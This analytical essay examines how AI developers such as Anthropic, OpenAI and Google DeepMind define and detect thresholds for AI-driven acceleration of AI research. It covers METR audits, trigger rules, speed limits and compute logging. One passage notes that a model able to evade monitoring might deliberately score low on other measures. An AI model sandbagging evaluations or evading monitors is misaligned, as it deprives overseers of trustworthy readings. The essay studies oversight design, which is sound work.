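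Measurement error complicates the choice. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was about 12 hours, below the 27-hour trigger, but its confidence interval extended to 66 hours. At the current pace, a company using central estimates would have waited about four more months before acting, while a more cautious company using the top of the interval would have started at once. By November, when the frontier was at about 40 hours, either rule would have triggered a response. A company that started its response at 40 hours would have 210 days before models reached 160 hours, a month more than the security work requires.

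Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023, originally included such a margin, a sixfold buffer. The buffer applied to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so its similarity to the factor of 5.9 is a coincidence. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It dropped the requirement because evaluators could not confidently predict how large a buffer they needed.

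A buffer in effective compute also gives less warning as progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year at the baseline pace and 81-fold at double that pace. A sixfold buffer would last 298 days at the baseline pace but 149 days at double the pace, which is shorter than the 180-day response.

The same 2024 revision lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often but less thoroughly. At the 2024 doubling time of 185 days, time horizons grew 1.4-fold in the extra three months. They now grow 1.8-fold in the same period, so the longer interval needs a larger margin than it did in 2024.

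### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's policy originally had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of an AI system to copy itself and survive without human help. The company tested for it partly with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI research, which it has since redefined several times.

| Policy in force from | Threshold for AI research |
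|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI |
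| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |

Older versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, including the one in effect in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Showing that a model was far enough away worked while models failed at research tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A model that passes every task in a test could be slightly or far above the level of the hardest task.

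Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect two weeks later, replaced the entry-level threshold with one based on the pace of progress. Readers noticed that its wording could mean either doubling the pace or doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes an uplift of at least 4, whereas under the productivity reading, Kwa's estimate of an uplift above 2 would have put Anthropic over the threshold by the spring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the pace of progress, which the company called a clarification.

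The July definition covers two cases. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of progress, so forecasts count as well as measurements. The doubling must plausibly be substantially due to automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

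The July revision also made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI assistance kept it constant. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which could have met the April definition. It would not meet the July definition, because it would be no faster than before. Anthropic explained that in such a case the trend might continue, because the slowdown from other causes could keep cancelling out the gains from AI. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. This is a sensible reason, though Anthropic changed the definition one week before the date its next risk report would cover.

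Even the doubling that METR found in October may not meet the July definition, which requires progress to be twice as fast as in the past and twice as fast as Anthropic would expect today without AI. If AI caused 80% of the doubling, progress was only about 1.74 times as fast as it would have been without AI. With that same share, overall progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast as in the past for AI's contribution to reach a factor of 2. Cotra summarised the definition as a comparison with the fastest earlier pace only when she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The text gives her reading some support, because the requirement that automation be a substantial cause would be redundant if AI had to account for the whole doubling.

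### The path to the November determination

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the staff survey and objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. It recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, covered models as of 15 July and addressed the acceleration of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025.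 But it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report, which was 1.5% below the threshold. No published estimate of acceleration is nearly that precise. METR's later estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the 1.97 figure could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

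Public estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put it at 1.5 or more. The card for a later Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR's November assessment at about 1.9. This rise does not show that progress kept accelerating over those weeks, because each new model also gave analysts more data on the same trend.

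Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The amended prospectus also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its review on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

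The next day Anthropic filed another amendment, announcing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card and the filing are compatible because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

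Anthropic disclosed the determination in a prospectus, and investors can sue a company that leaves a material fact out of one. Because of this duty to inform investors, Anthropic may have disclosed the determination sooner than it would have on its own schedule. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next one could have come as late as mid-February.

### How much warning was lost

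If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, its determination came at least 118 days late. At the current doubling time, time horizons grew about 2.2-fold in that period. That delay would use up nearly half of the 270 days in the earlier example. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in October, when METR judged that the pace had probably doubled, the determination was only a few weeks late.

But the threshold also covers expected progress, so Anthropic could have acted before it observed a doubling. In August its private central estimate was already just below 2, and it believed that AI was helping to sustain the faster trend. A company in that position might well expect its next models to bring the pace to double. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it did not yet attribute the original speed-up to AI.

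The definition doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic should look or how confident it has to be, so the same evidence could have justified a determination in August or in November. A more precise rule might require the company to act once it estimates a better than even chance that the pace will double within six months. Evaluators could later check that forecast against what happened.

Outsiders also have less to check in an expectation than in a measurement. As Zinner points out, Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing, or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Forecasts for a future model were among the evidence that Anthropic had METR redact. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which is a good reason to use forecasts. But the public now has to trust both the forecast and the company's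 interpretation of it.

Whether the determination was early or late also depends on how much acceleration is dangerous. If the danger begins at a doubled pace, Anthropic left itself no margin. If the danger is a much faster takeoff, a doubled pace can serve as a trigger, which fits METR's description of it as an early warning. For example, if the acceleration factor doubled every year, it would grow 1.67-fold over the 270 days it takes to notice and respond, so a trigger of 2 would leave enough time to respond before the factor reached about 3.3. This margin can be calculated for time horizons but not yet for the acceleration factor, because nobody knows how fast the factor is growing.

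### What crossing the threshold changed

Anthropic's old policy demanded a stronger response. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it set out the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause development. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published alongside the rewrite, anticipates that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

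Anthropic plans several measures for the AI research threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of its models' alignment, including studies of their internal workings
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do
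- risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

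Some of the planned work began before the determination. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and METR had reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Crossing the threshold therefore did not stop any training run or release, and outsiders cannot yet tell which safeguards Anthropic adopted sooner because of it.

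The policy still provides for delays in two situations. If Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither condition is easy to meet while several companies are close in capability and know little about each other's unreleased models.

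Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the AI research threshold, but a doubled pace is a property of a series of models. The company has determined that it met the threshold but says its newest released model did not. It could therefore argue that no current model is highly capable. The two delay provisions would then depend on whether such a model is imminent. The rule requiring outside review of heavily redacted reports also depends on the term, although the planned measures include outside review anyway.

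The milder response may have made the determination easier. If crossing the threshold had still required Anthropic to halt work, few executives would have wanted to announce it based on a forecast, especially just before selling shares. A company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold when doing so has few consequences, but the announcement then also does less to protect people.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

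OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same risk. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Both companies revise these documents from time to time.

| Company | Threshold based on pace | Threshold based on what AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Double the pace, observed or expected | Replace all of its researchers at up to five times the cost |
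| OpenAI (April 2025) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "High": help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would; "Critical": do research at a superhuman level |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Automate the work of any team improving AI at Google, at comparable cost |

OpenAI's pace threshold comes much later than Anthropic's. The framework calls it a lagging indicator of the "Critical" level, and the superhuman researcher the leading one. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm that progress was five times as fast, its models would have advanced as much as they would in 20 months at the 2024 pace. But OpenAI committed to a stricter response, which is to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its "High" threshold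 comes earlier and requires stronger security. That threshold effectively measures uplift, so judging whether a model had reached it would require the kind of trials and surveys that have proved hard to interpret.

Google DeepMind's wording leaves open what counts as "substantially" faster, but its framework explicitly separates the alert threshold from the critical level. The company sets the threshold for its early warning evaluations so that a model should trip the alert before reaching the critical level. The gap between the two is the margin that the formula calculates, though the framework does not give a number for it.

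The laws in this area mostly regulate procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set their thresholds. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, and does not name a level of AI research automation that would trigger a duty. The European Union's AI Act uses an amount of training compute as its numerical trigger. The Act's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when they assess systemic risks, but leaves developers to define the levels.

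Under both systems, the company largely chooses its own trigger. SB 53 can hold a company to its published definition, but that does little good if the definition depends on what the company expects or finds plausible.

### Choosing between test and field triggers

Companies can tie a trigger to test results or to measures of real research. A time horizon of 27 hours is a definite test result, and another evaluator can repeat the test if the company disputes it. A doubling of the pace of research due to AI is much closer to what people fear, but METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to form even an uncertain view on it.

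Triggers based on tests are prone to false alarms. If horizons on real research are shorter than test horizons by Naam's factor of 33, such a trigger would go off about 530 days too early. A company that has to bear the cost of safeguards for that long is likely to change the policy. Anthropic made a similar change to its threshold for autonomous replication in October 2024. It concluded that the abilities it had originally specified would not require stricter safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further evaluation.

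Test triggers can also fail in the opposite direction when the response is expensive, because the company then benefits from low scores. If weak testing halves the measured horizon, a model that appears to reach the 27-hour trigger has a horizon of 54 hours. The company then has 165 days before models reach a 160-hour horizon, 15 fewer than it needs. If the model passed the trigger just after a test, only 75 days remain when the company finds out.

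With field triggers, missed alarms are the greater danger. If results arrive 180 days late, the company has to act at the equivalent of an 8-hour time horizon, a twentieth of the level that matters. The effect on real research might then be too small to distinguish from noise. Field triggers also leave companies more room for interpretation. During 2026, Anthropic had to decide what baseline to use, how much of the acceleration AI had caused and whether the trend would continue. Reasonable people disagreed on all three questions, and any of them could have delayed the determination.

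The right trigger depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed alarm costs *M*, acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* that AI has reached the level satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed alarm would be 20 times as bad as a false one, it is worth acting whenever the probability that a threshold has been crossed is above about 5%. In July, most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold. Even if they had thought there was only a 30% chance that it had, a response would have been justified as long as a missed alarm was at least 2.4 times as bad as a false one.

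A company and the public will often weigh false and missed alarms differently. Most false alarms hurt the company, by delaying its products and letting competitors gain ground, whereas a missed alarm could harm everyone. If the company bears all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed one, a missed alarm is only twice as bad for the company as a false one, and it will want a probability above 33% before it acts. At 30% it would wait, although the public would be better off if it responded. This is a reason to let someone other than the company judge whether it has crossed a threshold, even if its staff are completely honest about the evidence.

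The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Keeping fuller logs of AI-written work costs little, so a company can reasonably start doing so on the basis of a benchmark score that might be inflated. Halting development could make the company lose its position in the market, so it would reasonably want evidence that is harder to distort. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements, but it did not define any for AI research.

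## Combining early and hard-to-game measures

A company that uses both a benchmark and a field measure needs a rule for combining them. Under an "either" rule, it acts as soon as one of them raises an alarm. Under a "both" rule, it waits until both have done so. Under a staged rule, a benchmark alarm triggers a field audit, in which evaluators examine real research inside the company. The company adopts provisional safeguards while it waits for the result.

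### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark detects 95% of cases in which AI research automation has reached a dangerous level, but gives a false alarm in 40% of cases in which it has not. An audit detects 80% of the dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. These figures are invented, and we assume for now that the two measures' errors are independent.

The either rule misses a real case only if both measures miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the time, so it catches 99%. It avoids a false alarm only if both measures avoid it, which happens 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of the time, so its false-alarm rate is 43%. The both rule catches 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of real cases and raises false alarms in 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of the others.

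These percentages leave out time. Suppose the benchmark result is available immediately and the audit takes 90 days, slightly longer than METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. The table covers one year under each rule and counts provisional safeguards as protection.

| Rule | Real cases caught | False alarms | Average days unprotected in a real case | Average days of unneeded safeguards otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
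| Either | 99% | 43% | 7 | 154 |
| Both | 76% | 2% | 156 | 6 |
| Staged | 76% confirmed, 95% at least provisionally | 2% confirmed, 40% at least provisionally | 71 | 42 |

The staged rule reaches the same final verdicts as the both rule, but the company has safeguards during the audit, while time horizons grow about 1.8-fold at the current pace. This cuts the unprotected time by more than half. It also adds an average of 36 days of unneeded safeguards, but these are only provisional, such as fuller logs or a ban on using the new model for research. Even if provisional safeguards worked only half as well as full ones, the unprotected time would be equivalent to 113 days, still well below the both rule's 156.

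Most of the remaining 71 days come from the 19% of real cases in which the benchmark gives an alarm and the audit wrongly dismisses it. In another 5%, the benchmark gives no alarm, so no audit starts. A company that wanted to avoid audits could make these missed alarms more common by testing its models weakly. Evaluators could counter this by also auditing on a fixed schedule or at random, whatever the benchmark result.

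The benchmark may also be slower than assumed in the example. Testing one model can show that it has reached a given level, but detecting a change of pace requires testing several. In simulations with synthetic data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. If the alarm took 75 days and the audit another 90, time horizons would have nearly tripled before the company had a confirmed result.

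### Shared errors

The calculation depends heavily on the two measures going wrong for unrelated reasons. This would not hold if, for example, the auditors had little other evidence and repeated the benchmark's result in half of all cases.

| Auditors repeat the benchmark's verdict | Real cases the either rule misses | False alarms under the both rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 2% |
| Half the time | 3% | 21% |
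| Always | 5% | 40% |

Each rule loses the advantage a company would choose it for. The either rule misses more real cases, and the both and staged rules confirm many more false ones. If the auditors always reach the same result as the benchmark, the audit adds only a 90-day delay.

METR's assessment of Anthropic has some of this overlap, because its main published evidence came from Anthropic's capability index. If a company took an early warning from such an index and confirmed it with an acceleration factor calculated from the same index, it would be counting the same test scores twice. METR's judgment rests on more than the index, but outsiders cannot tell how much independent support the redacted evidence gave.

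A long list of measures can hide a shared weakness. Chan and colleagues note that two of their other metrics, comparisons of human and AI teams and improvements in compute efficiency, share many of the weaknesses of benchmarks. For example, both depend on how evaluators set up the tests. If a dashboard combined these two metrics with benchmark scores, a single flaw in the tests could distort all three.

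Combinations work best when the measures have different weaknesses and come from different sources. Training on similar tasks inflates benchmark scores but not the number of releases, while wasted tokens inflate compute records but not benchmark scores. Even measures of different things can share errors if one company supplies the data. If the company leaves an unreleased model out of its records, its capability scores, uplift estimates and figures for internal compute use may all be too low. One possible component is a secret test set. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that outside organisations could run such a test and publish only the results.

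### Metrics that offset each other

Chan and colleagues give an example of two of their 14 metrics that are more informative together: how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, and the share of AI-generated work that has defects. Greater use of AI in decisions might only mean that its advice has improved, and more defects might matter little if people use the work for minor tasks. If both rise at once, the company is relying more on AI while the AI's work gets worse, which Chan and colleagues think could raise significant concerns.

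Both measures may also make the situation look safer than it is. Researchers may understate AI's part in decisions, and a company's checks may be worse at catching AI's mistakes than at catching people's. Low readings on both would therefore be less reassuring than they seem.

Chan and colleagues propose metrics without setting a threshold, so neither measure would constrain anyone until a company or government attached a rule to it. Companies would collect most of the data and could use them in their own safety policies. Governments would receive some of the figures in confidence, including those on high-stakes decisions, compute and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Outside groups would start by using public sources to estimate figures such as headcount and the distribution of compute. Those estimates are rougher than a company's own, but they would not share all its errors.

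### Kaplan's set of measures

Kaplan's alternative to a limit based only on pretraining loss also combines several measures. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan would track loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking overall capability would cover the gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

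A model that can hide its intentions from a monitor may also be able to score low on other measures on purpose. If a model is good at evading monitoring, a company should give less weight to reassuring results from those measures.

If each measure had its own limit and a company had to act when it crossed any of them, the strictest limit would determine when it had to act. At present that would probably be the limit on research speed, since Anthropic has already announced that it met its threshold for this. The proposal, as 凤凰网 describes it, lists what to track but sets no limits, so someone would still have to choose them.

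The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Kaplan also wants outside checks, by evaluators embedded in the companies and by independent testers. It adds that neither Pachocki's essay nor one by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, includes such checks. Evaluators could confirm the readings, but unless a law gave them more power, the company would still decide how to respond.

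### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined principles for a law that would include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI improving itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend this wait substantially.

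The wait depends on overall capability, so it can begin before anyone has shown that AI is speeding up research. This avoids the slowest part of a field measurement. The proposal resembles the staged rule because the wait is a provisional safeguard that gives evaluators time to investigate.

The length of the wait determines which tests or investigations can be finished in that time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for the law. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in ten business days, so two weeks is enough for a round of tests. An investigation like METR's at Anthropic would take 77 days, which is within the range Amodei recommends.

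A waiting period also makes a new model's uplift harder to measure, because capabilities researchers are not using it. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's safety and security staff may use a new model during the wait. Evaluators could measure how much the model speeds up the staff's work, or run a short trial with outside researchers.

Häggström, a mathematician, objects that the 14-day wait would achieve almost nothing, and wants Anthropic to stop instead. If AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of models, six waits would add only 84 days, even if no other progress happened during them. Waits of 90 days would add 540 days. The Straits Times reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time, and that he thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

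A fixed wait also ends regardless of what the evaluators find. Under a true staged rule, the end of the wait would depend on the audit, and in Amodei's proposal this would require the agency to extend the wait. A company could also game the trigger by dividing a large improvement among several models, none of them "significantly" better than the one before. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait.

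Enforcing the wait would require another measure, since a company could use the model in secret. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, including which model it used and for what purpose, and that auditors check the log. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. Auditors could use the log to verify a waiting period, and it would also show how much compute goes to capabilities research.

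Parekh writes that Amodei's proposed law would let the government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides which of its models count as advancing the frontier.

Embedded evaluators have no power to block a model on their own. 凤凰网 relays a September CNBC report in which Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking supervision, compares them with the officials who work inside large banks. Those officials can order a bank to stop a line of business or limit its growth, whereas Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thinks that evaluators whom a company chooses and can ignore would look much like an internal compliance department. The testers' power to block a model would partly answer this criticism if the testers could see what the evaluators found.

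### Room to pick a convenient measure

If a company can choose which measure to publish after seeing the results, adding measures gives it more chances to find a reassuring one. If five measures were each as accurate as the audit in the example and had independent errors, at least one would give no alarm in 67% of real cases (1 − 0.8⁵).

The extra measures become an advantage if the company fixes the rule for combining them beforehand. If it has to act whenever at least three of the five give an alarm, and their errors are independent, it catches 94% of real cases and has false alarms in only about 0.1% of the others. Shared errors would make these figures worse, but the company could no longer choose among the results.

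The rule also has to cover what each result means. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that safety tests usually rest on an unstated assumption that a model which fails the chosen tasks probably lacks the dangerous ability. If a company states and defends such assumptions before testing, others can notice when it changes them to suit the outcome.

Definitions need the same treatment. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to decide which work counts as capabilities research. They want a definition that experts would apply in much the same way, even if those experts disagreed about how useful the work was. When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research outside the limit.

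No rule can stay fixed for long, because benchmarks become saturated and trials stop working. A company could announce changes in advance and report results under both the old and new rules for a few months. Readers would then see whether a result that raised an alarm under the old rules passed under the new ones.

### Conflicting readings

Disagreement between measures can also become a reason to wait. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, METR introduced its time horizon measure in 2025 and published a trial that year that found no significant productivity gain from AI. A company that required both kinds of evidence before acting would have waited for a trial to show an uplift. METR's next trial was inconclusive, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had already sped up by then.

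Some findings appear to conflict because they address different questions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. These findings are compatible because AI can greatly speed up research that it cannot yet do alone.

When measures of the same thing disagree, a company can weight them by how reliable they are. In the worked example, a benchmark alarm is 95/40, or about 2.4, times as likely in a real case as in a false one. For an audit alarm the ratio is 80/5, or 16. Multiplying the odds of danger by the right ratio for each result gives the new odds. If there was a 20% chance of danger beforehand, the chances become:

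| Benchmark | Audit | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Not finished | 37% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 90% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 11% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 25% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 0.4% |

The company could decide in advance to use provisional safeguards when the probability is above 5% and the full response when it is above 50%. This rule would cover every combination in the table. The company would introduce provisional safeguards as soon as the benchmark raised an alarm, and would keep them even if the audit found nothing, because the probability would still be 11%.

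Keeping these safeguards would reduce the average unprotected time in a real case from 71 to 18 days. It would also raise the time with unneeded safeguards from 42 to 146 days, so only the least burdensome would be worth keeping. The company should also set a deadline for the audit and treat the benchmark alarm as confirmed if the audit isn't finished by then. Otherwise the company could avoid the full response by supplying records slowly.

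The weights are only as accurate as the catch and false-alarm rates used to set them, and nobody has measured those rates for a takeoff. Evaluators could start with rough estimates and correct them as they learn which alarms were justified. Even a rough rule would make people argue about the estimates before they see the results and know which answer would suit them.

### Scarce auditors

Audits also take skilled people away from other safety work. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Auditing four companies every quarter would take about 440 person-weeks a year, roughly the work of ten people. In the example, with a 20% chance of danger each time, the benchmark would raise an alarm in 51% of cases, so the staged rule would need about half as many audits, plus any random ones.

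Finding ten qualified people is harder than paying them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) argues that the capacity to check AI systems is not growing along with their capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Such tools could handle routine checks, freeing auditors to examine research practices.

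The shortage can create shared errors. METR designed the time horizon measure, audited Anthropic and is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If METR misjudged how tests relate to real research, the same mistake could affect the early warning and the audit at both companies. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, which reduces this risk if they form their own judgments about the same questions.

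Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight. In the worked example, if understaffing cut the share of real cases an audit caught from 80% to 40%, the staged rule would confirm only 38% of real cases. A company would then do better to pay for fewer but thorough audits than to run a superficial one after every alarm.
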